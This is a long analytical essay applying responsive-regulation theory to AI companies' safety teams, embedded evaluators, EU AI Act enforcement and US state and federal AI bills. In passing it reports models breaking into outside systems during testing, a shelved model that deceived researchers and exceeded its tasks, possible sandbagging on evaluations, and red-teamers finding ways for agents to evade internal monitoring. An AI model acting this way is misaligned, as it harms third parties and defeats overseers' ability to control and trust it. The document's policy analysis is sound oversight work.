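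They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. This is a bigger problem for responsive regulation than random turnover would be. Suppose half of all recruits are tough, but 30 percent of tough inspectors leave each year, compared with 10 percent of soft ones. The agency will eventually have one tough inspector for every three soft ones, even if no inspector changes their mind or accepts a favor.

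Later research on officials who move between government and industry is mixed. Zheng (2015), in *The revolving door*, describes a growing number of studies that found either no conclusive sign of capture or more aggressive regulation. One explanation is that officials who want industry jobs have a reason to show off their expertise. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, complain that the debate still treats the revolving door as a single practice that is either good or bad.

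None of this tests rotation directly. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill came closer in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Familiarity may have made the auditors more lenient, but a factory may also learn what a particular auditor looks for and fix that first. The inspection records that Basbug and colleagues analyzed cannot be used to test the effect of rotation in laboratories, because each laboratory kept the same team throughout.

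The model can estimate the harm from rotating officers. Replacing the officer every three years on average makes q at least 1/3, which lowers a d of 0.95 to 0.63, below the threshold. Replacing the officer every four years leaves it at 0.71. Good files reduce the harm, because the next officer can still respond to what the laboratory did. But files cannot transfer the trust that led nursing directors to take a familiar inspector aside, or that let Eastern's health physicists correct people in private. A university could keep the same officer for routine visits and send a different one to the formal inspection each year.

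### Turnover at AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent of a professor who stays for 25 years. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team in October 2026 after three and a half years, he wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

The venture capital firm SignalFire has published retention rates, which Fortune (2025) reported. They show how many employees were still at a company two years after joining, and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* specifies that these people joined between 2021 and early 2023. If people leave independently and at a steady rate, the chance that two colleagues both stay for one year equals the chance that one of them stays for two, so the figures convert directly into q:

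| | Still there after two years | q for a pair of colleagues over one year | Weight if d is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 0.33 | 0.64 |

OpenAI falls just below the threshold, but this is weaker evidence of trouble than it seems, because the figures cover all employees, not only safety staff and the researchers they oversee, and describe people who joined years ago. The calculation also treats a year as one round, which is too long. Robinson worked on the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), or about one every three and a half months. With rounds that short, q at OpenAI is only about 0.11 and the weight is about 0.88, so ordinary turnover should not end cooperation between people who deal with each other that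 often.

Fast hiring causes a different problem, which is that most working relationships are new even though few people leave. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If safety staff are typical in this respect, then among all possible pairs of a safety employee and a researcher, only about a quarter are pairs in which both people have been there longer than that.

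Reorganizations can end many relationships at once. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists several at OpenAI. The company announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. It disbanded the AGI Readiness team that October and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Later in 2026 the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after two years in the post, and the safety teams began reporting to a vice president for both research and safety.

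When a team dissolves, the people the company made a promise to are no longer there to insist on it. Merging a safety team into research is harder to judge. OpenAI's chief research officer argued that the merger would involve safety staff earlier in decisions about models. It should also make dealings between the two sides more frequent, which tit-for-tat requires. Critics answered that a team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Both may be right, since the conditions that favor cooperation also favor capture.

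### What Coxon and Robinson knew

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was on the regulated side of the relationship. He was a pretraining researcher, helping to build the models, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. When such a person leaves, a safety team loses a potential informant. Coxon also left the industry, so no safety team at another AI company will benefit from his candor.

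Robinson had led OpenAI's transparency work. The reports he helped write remain available, but a finished report seldom shows which warnings its authors removed, who objected, or what a product team promised to fix after the launch. If nobody wrote these things down, his successor will have to rely on colleagues' memories and may not know when a product team repeats a promise it has already broken.

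A log of warnings and promises would help, but companies have reasons not to keep one. The Next Web reports that 42 state attorneys general have subpoenaed OpenAI for information including its internal policies. Lawyers who expect more subpoenas may well prefer that staff raise doubts aloud rather than in writing. Eastern's scientists resisted records for a similar reason.

### Resignation as a sanction

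Resigning in public harms the company, so it resembles a sanction at the top of the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite observed that an agency has trouble making its threats believable when its only real power is drastic. Resignation is even more drastic for the person using it, who loses the job and any later chance to object.

People who resign give up more influence the longer they would have stayed. Suppose a safety researcher's influence is worth 1 unit a year. If each year is weighted at 0.95 of the year before, staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units. At 0.76, the figure for Anthropic in the table, staying is worth about 4. If the researcher's influence has already shrunk to a tenth, staying is worth only 0.4, and a newspaper article might achieve more. Resignation is therefore most attractive to people the company no longer listens to, and the company may lose little when they leave.

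The resignations of 2026 attracted attention. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 104 million views within a day. Robinson argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should plan as carefully as nuclear power plants do, with layers of backup. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. That reply does not show that his resignation changed anything. Earlier the same week, before his essay appeared, OpenAI had shelved a model that failed its safety tests.

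Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Unlike Coxon, he can repeat the criticism next year as an insider with newer information. But a company can more easily tolerate criticism from someone who stays, and not every employee can count on keeping their job after criticizing their employer. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though nobody has linked this to Robinson's departure.

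Each person can resign only once, but employees who threaten to resign together may never have to do it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. The threat worked because the company could not have operated without them. A few safety researchers don't have that leverage unless the people who build the models would leave with them. Coxon was one of those builders, and resigning alone left one fewer who might have joined such a threat.

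## What an AI company's safety team can do short of blocking a launch

Safety staff who stay at an AI company have to work through its procedures. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if a model has one. The frameworks also name who makes the final decision on a launch, which is rarely the safety team.

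### Who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test each new frontier model before release and send the group a report on what it can do. A model reaches the "High" level if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could create a new kind of threat. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

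OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes every final decision and can do so without the group, which cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but the rules on decision-making do not give the advisory group a right to bring a case to the board.

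OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the reasons for its recommendations, and employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, also requires a written justification for accepting any remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions later occurs, a safety officer can point to it, which is easier than reopening the whole argument.

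Anthropic gives more power to one named person. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to deploy a model. They first share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the directors. Staff can report violations to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and the third version, from February 2026, added regular published reports on risk.

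In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Researchers can hardly ignore someone of his rank, unlike the biosafety officers whom Eastern's professors ignored. But he also has an interest in the research he is supposed to restrain.

Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sends the response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold to committees "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A product manager can't get a launch approved by pressuring a single officer, but the framework doesn't specify which council decides.

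The difference between advising and deciding matters when people agree about the facts but not about how much risk to accept. Suppose a chief executive will launch a model if the chance of a serious accident is below 5 percent, while the advisers would accept only 1 percent. If everyone puts the chance at 3 percent, the model launches over the advisers' objection. If further tests raise the estimate to 6 percent, the chief executive also refuses to launch. Advisers can change the chief executive's estimate of the risk much more easily than the 5 percent limit, so their most useful power is often to ask for tests.

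### A ladder of responses

The frameworks do not rank the measures open to a safety team, but OpenAI's rules and its conduct in 2026 supply most of a sanction ladder:

| Step | Who holds the power at OpenAI | Cost to the product team | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal advice | Any safety employee | A conversation | Seldom recorded |
| Request for more tests | The advisory group | Days or weeks | Astra, August 2026 |
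| Written objection | Any employee | Time to answer, and a lasting record | Seldom public |
| Required fixes | Leadership, usually on advice | Staff time, computing power and delay | New monitoring, August 2026 |
| Limited or staged release | Leadership | Fewer users and interrupted tasks | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Restricted internal use | Leadership | Researchers lose a tool | A long-running model, 2026 |
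| Appeal | The chief executive, then the board | Delay and damaged relationships | Seldom public |
| Disclosure to outsiders | Leadership | Publicity, and less room to retreat | Astra, August 2026 |
| Refusal of release | Leadership or the board | The loss of that version | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
| Safety documents before training continues (proposed) | Not settled | Idle training runs | None yet |

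Informal advice is probably the most common step and certainly the hardest to study. Only three of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. Little research on AI companies is therefore comparable to the six years of fieldwork at Eastern.

The first formal step is to ask for more tests. The advisory group can request a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to misuse the model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level, the first to do so.

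OpenAI treated doubt about the model as a reason for stricter safeguards. This is a good rule because it gives the product team a reason to test the model thoroughly. If missing evidence didn't count against the model, a team that expected trouble from a bad result would have a reason not to look for one.

Employees can submit written objections through OpenAI's procedure for raising concerns, and the company promises to investigate reports that someone broke the framework. But a launch can be reckless without breaking the framework. The decision-making rules do not require leadership to answer an adviser who disagrees, or to record the dissent separately from the group's recommendation. Requiring leadership to answer in writing before launch would take little effort and would make the objection harder to forget.

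Required fixes can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that during testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided project by project what could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) on models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. New monitoring needs about 20 units of computing power for every 100 it covers, or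 a sixth of the total. OpenAI moved safety research into the approved environments first, so that people whose work could reduce the danger waited less than others.

OpenAI also made pausing the default when staff are unsure whether an alarm is real. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But the system may take another 30 minutes to issue the alert, so a model could keep going for an hour.

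Later controls are faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November rules, describes training models offline, with an automatic stop if monitoring detects that one has got online. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

A staged release lets the product team launch while the company holds back the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with stronger protections against harmful hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking tools and warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Customers whose work is disrupted will complain to the product team, which then has a reason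 to press for looser safeguards. To answer those complaints, the safety team needs to know how often the safeguards flag legitimate work by mistake.

The company can also restrict its own staff's access to a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model built for very long tasks saw unwanted behavior that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, retrained the model and added monitoring. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

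This is the clearest example of a company escalating enforcement and then easing it. Its weakness, which a university inspection doesn't share, is that OpenAI designed the fix, tested it and judged the result itself.

The chief executive of OpenAI already has the final decision, so appealing to them is useful only when someone else made the decision on their behalf. The board is a more meaningful place to appeal. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board's safety committee could delay a release, though directors can review a dispute only if they hear about it.

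Disclosure has few consequences for a company at first, but once OpenAI had told the public that Astra might be dangerous, it could not easily release the model without visible precautions. Disclosure to a government may have less effect. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release, reports OpenAI president Greg Brockman as saying that the company went through the standard testing process with the government, which asked for no changes. The commentary infers from this that the government's testers did not understand the model, but they may instead have found OpenAI's precautions adequate.

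### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI used the top step less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

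*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's account of those tests, in which the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which is when such behavior is most dangerous.

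The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch over a safety problem, but it is weaker evidence that the safety team can force the company to do so. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to the chief executive or a designee, and a decision by a leader who already agrees with the advisers does not test their power. As with a university office, a launch stopped over the chief executive's objection would be much better evidence.

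The refusal also set OpenAI back less than it might seem. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The company lost about a month of offering a better product, and the work it had put into the shelved version.

Suppose an improved model earns a company 10 units more per month than the old one, and a serious accident would cost it 1,000 units. If a safer successor will be ready in a month, refusing a launch costs 10 units, and a company that cares only about money should refuse once the chance of an accident exceeds 1 percent. If the successor is a year away, refusing costs 120 units and the threshold is 12 percent. A company that releases models often can therefore justify refusing one at a much lower risk, as long as the next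 version doesn't have the same fault.

The case also differs from the sanctions Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. OpenAI shelved the model because of how it behaved, and the public accounts do not accuse its developers of breaking a rule. A careful team and a careless one would presumably both have lost the launch if their models had failed the same tests. The closest comparison is a qualified person rejecting a bad batch of vaccine, because the defect may be nobody's fault.

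Most of OpenAI's ladder responds to risk, whereas responsive regulation responds to people's conduct. Under responsive regulation, a team that hid a bad test result would face closer review of its later models, while a team that reported its own mistake would get help and more lenient treatment. OpenAI covers violations in a couple of sentences of its framework, promising "appropriate and proportional corrective action" without listing any. Eastern covered the same subject in 12 pages and still did not settle what to do about repeated minor lapses.

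A ladder based on risk makes sense for dangerous models, since a team's good record does not make its next model safe. But it leaves the safety team few ways to reward cooperation, and a manager who reports a problem early may only be delayed sooner.

### Outsiders with a desk in the building

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted third parties to keep friendly inspectors from becoming too lenient. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both brought outside evaluators into their offices for a similar purpose.

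In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

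A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement also has rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

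Evaluators working inside a company can learn things that a published report would not reveal. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents as of July 2026. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and found that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to such runs, though the credit is not solely the outside researchers', because the breach at Hugging Face had exposed much the same gap.

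These evaluators are weaker than the third parties Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, which could have taken a firm to court themselves. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI see a great deal, but their main sanction is publication. A company could still launch over their objections and accept the bad press.

The limits on publication weaken even that sanction. A narrow redaction may protect a trade secret or keep a dangerous technique from people who would misuse it, which is in everyone's interest. A delay that lasts past the launch is a bigger problem, because readers learn about a risk only after the decision to launch has been made. Delay weakens deterrence in Scholz's model, and it does the same here for a company that worries mostly about its reputation.

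Using four evaluators should make capture harder, but only if they examine the same things, so that a company would have to win over all of them to hide a problem. If one evaluator studies monitoring and another studies alignment, a company that wanted leniency on monitoring would need to win over only the first. Some overlap between their assignments would therefore improve the check, though it would duplicate work.

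The evaluators also depend on the companies for access. By law, a bank cannot expel its examiners, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to phrase their criticism gently. METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring is some evidence that this dependence has not silenced METR.

### Does the theory fit?

AI companies meet the condition of having graded sanctions better than they meet the other four conditions for escalating sanctions to work. They have far more options between a warning and a shutdown than Texas Tech's safety office had, and OpenAI used at least five of them between July and September 2026.

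Repeated dealings are easier to get than the high stakes of a launch suggest. OpenAI has launched models every few months, and even more often in the autumn of 2026. But an adviser who serves only one year may deal with three or four launches and then leave, taking any knowledge that wasn't recorded. OpenAI can reappoint advisers for continuity, but its leaders make that decision, and the advisers may have annoyed them.

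A safety team's frequent dealings with researchers help only if the first mistake is survivable. For the worst risks, the team needs something closer to a required approval. OpenAI's rules for Critical models come close to this by requiring safeguards during development.

Observing conduct is hard for different reasons at an AI company than in a university laboratory. A safety officer sees a chemist twice a year, whereas every action of an AI model can leave a record, and software can read all of it. But the Hugging Face breach came from a model that nobody at OpenAI was monitoring, and the long-running model passed tests that did not resemble its actual use. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test. In its framework, OpenAI prudently tells staff to assume the worst plausible score if they suspect this, but they may fail to suspect it.

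The threat at the top of the pyramid has become more believable since September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But competition weakens the threat. The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI admits the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall danger. This may be reasonable, since a precaution achieves less when the same ability is available elsewhere, but it also lets a product team answer a safety objection by pointing to a competitor.

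A safety team's weakest point is its independence. Safety staff at AI companies typically receive part of their pay in shares, so a delayed launch can cost them money and lose them their colleagues' goodwill. The company can also reorganize the team, whereas a factory owner has no such power over the factory inspectorate. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

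Even a fully independent safety team could not rely on blocking launches, because a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing. Employees may also keep using a model after the company shelves it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to models the company has released, and covers internal use only in some cases. Its *Preparedness Framework* also covers powerful agents that only employees use. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it was adding reviews of large-scale internal use for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

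An earlier checkpoint would address this more directly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The goal is a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI admits that AI developers can't yet make one as rigorous. If someone outside the training team had to accept the documents, that person would have roughly the power of an IRB to keep a study from starting. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would make the documents mandatory.

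## External AI regulators and the choice between persuasion and penalty

A safety team inside an AI company usually needs the chief executive to carry out its threats. A government regulator has its own legal powers, but it sees much less of the work and oversees companies with far more money and expertise than it has. By December 2026 the European Union had a nearly complete enforcement pyramid for AI companies but had used only the mildest measures, at its base. California and New York had passed laws that added little beyond such measures, and Congress was considering bills that would add the severe sanctions at the top.

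### The EU's enforcement pyramid

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. Developers have to document their models, and developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

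These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office planned to spend that year working closely with developers, especially those that followed its voluntary Code of Practice. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to compel them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers designed to escalate in sequence:

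| Step | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal cooperation | Help developers comply | The main approach until August |
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | August, October and November |
| Structured dialogue | Discuss safeguards, and make a developer's promises binding | None |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself | None |
| Required measures | Order a developer to comply or add safeguards | None |
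| Fine | Take up to 3 percent of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Keep a model off the EU market | None |

The middle of this pyramid is unusually well developed. If a developer makes a binding promise to reduce a risk, the European Commission can drop the matter. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedures, lets it reopen the case if the developer breaks the promise. Forgiveness therefore comes with a written record, which Eastern's oral warnings lacked.

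The same regulation lets the Commission demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the inspectors do, which keeps the company from seeing the test questions and training its model to pass them.

When the Commission hires outside experts for an evaluation, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement guards against capture, but it could count against the evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and Christoph notes that few independent people are qualified to do this work.

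*Article 101* of the Act sets the same maximum fine, 3 percent of revenue, for withholding information and for breaking the rules. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding. If that were correct, a company expecting a 3 percent fine for what its documents revealed would do better to withhold them and pay the smaller fine.

### Can the EU carry out its threats?

A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue equals about 11 days of revenue. Christoph calculates that such a fine would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. That is a serious penalty, but a company might accept some risk of it to avoid delaying an important product by several months. The company can also appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 101*.

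Losing the European market could cost more. If a developer earned 20 percent of its revenue in the EU, two months without those sales would cost it 3.3 percent of its annual revenue. The Commission may hesitate to block sales because European customers would suffer too, as patients did when the US government stopped research at Duke. But it can keep one model off the market and leave the developer's older models on sale, which makes the threat more believable.

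The Commission also doesn't have to escalate one step at a time. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation, it can block a model before opening formal proceedings. This power answers Baldwin and Black's objection to gradual escalation if the Commission learns of the danger in time.

Italy's data protection authority has shown that a European regulator will use a severe sanction early. In March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT for including personal data in its answers without a legal basis, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy notices and controls. The ban was quick, reversible and tied to specific demands, unlike the stand-down at Fort Detrick.

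### Months of questions

The AI Office's first test began before it had any power to compel companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic also said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

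On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* contrasts them with the "very cooperative" supervision that came before. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU, so this is the regulated side's view. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of the next incident without relying on the company to report it.

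The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches in October. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

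Asking first was reasonable, since the Commission did not know what had happened. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between the breach and the Bloomberg report. The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, suggests that a penalty could take a long time. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law taking effect, but Christoph points out that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. X's first fine, of €120 million, came in December 2025.

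The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models were still in testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have contested that reading. If the lawyers are right, the EU's pyramid doesn't cover the period in which these models caused damage. Even if they are wrong, withdrawing a model from the market has no effect on one that was never released, and the pyramid has no step for ordering a company to pause or change internal work.

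Staffing is the other constraint. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If five developers each launched models as often as OpenAI did during Robinson's time there, they would launch about 17 a year. The unit could spend about two staff-years on each launch if it did nothing else. That is enough to examine some models thoroughly, but not to check everything the companies say about them. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups call for more capacity for such checks, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

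### State laws with a low top

American states rely mainly on publicity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The Paypers, a payments news site, summarizes all three laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

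The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability after the controversy over California's vetoed SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

This resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that California and New York do not require the regulator to approve each company's rules. A company can therefore make undemanding promises and keep them all, while a competitor that promises more risks more violations.

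The reporting duties also have a gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an early federal draft and finds that the states' definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, such as death or injury, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A developer might not have to report that its AI agent broke into another company if the agent hurt no one and did not deceive the developer.

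Neither California nor New York requires approval before a release or gives officials a power like the AI Office's to test models. If a report is missing, the state can ask for it, and after that its main option is to seek a fine. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company New York covers, and by Christoph's figures Alphabet takes in that much in less than two minutes.

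These fines alone can hardly deter a large company, but a finding that it broke its own safety promises might embarrass it in front of customers and investors. Blundell and colleagues' model of air pollution suggests that being publicly listed as a serious violator can harm a company beyond the fine.

Illinois adds a step between publication and punishment. From 2028, large developers will need an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can find a broken promise before it causes an incident. But Parker found that audits of Australian compliance programs worked better as advice to management than as assurance for regulators. A developer may also launch several more models before the first Illinois audit.

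### Three bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious proposals, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They would build different pyramids:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
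|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer and two colleagues |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive step | Evaluation without binding federal safety standards | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

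The FRONTIER Act adds a top sanction but few firm steps below it. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a version in July that had Republican support and, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained, would have taken precedence over some new state laws. Trahan's revision dropped that provision, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

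Under the MONITOR Act, an advanced model stays unreleased until someone approves it, so the Act works more like the qualified person's signature on a batch of vaccine than like a pyramid. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another blueprint for federal rules, warns that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency can assess every release. It suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could do the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

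The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, includes the most steps of the enforcement pyramid. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, so they would cover the period of internal use that the EU may have missed. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company like Hugging Face could then seek compensation without waiting for a regulator to act. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly wanted third parties to be able to sue.

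The draft's weakness is the order in which its measures would take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the regulator would have a drastic sanction and few smaller ones, which is the broken pyramid that Scott describes. At OpenAI's earlier pace, a developer would launch about five models in those 18 months.

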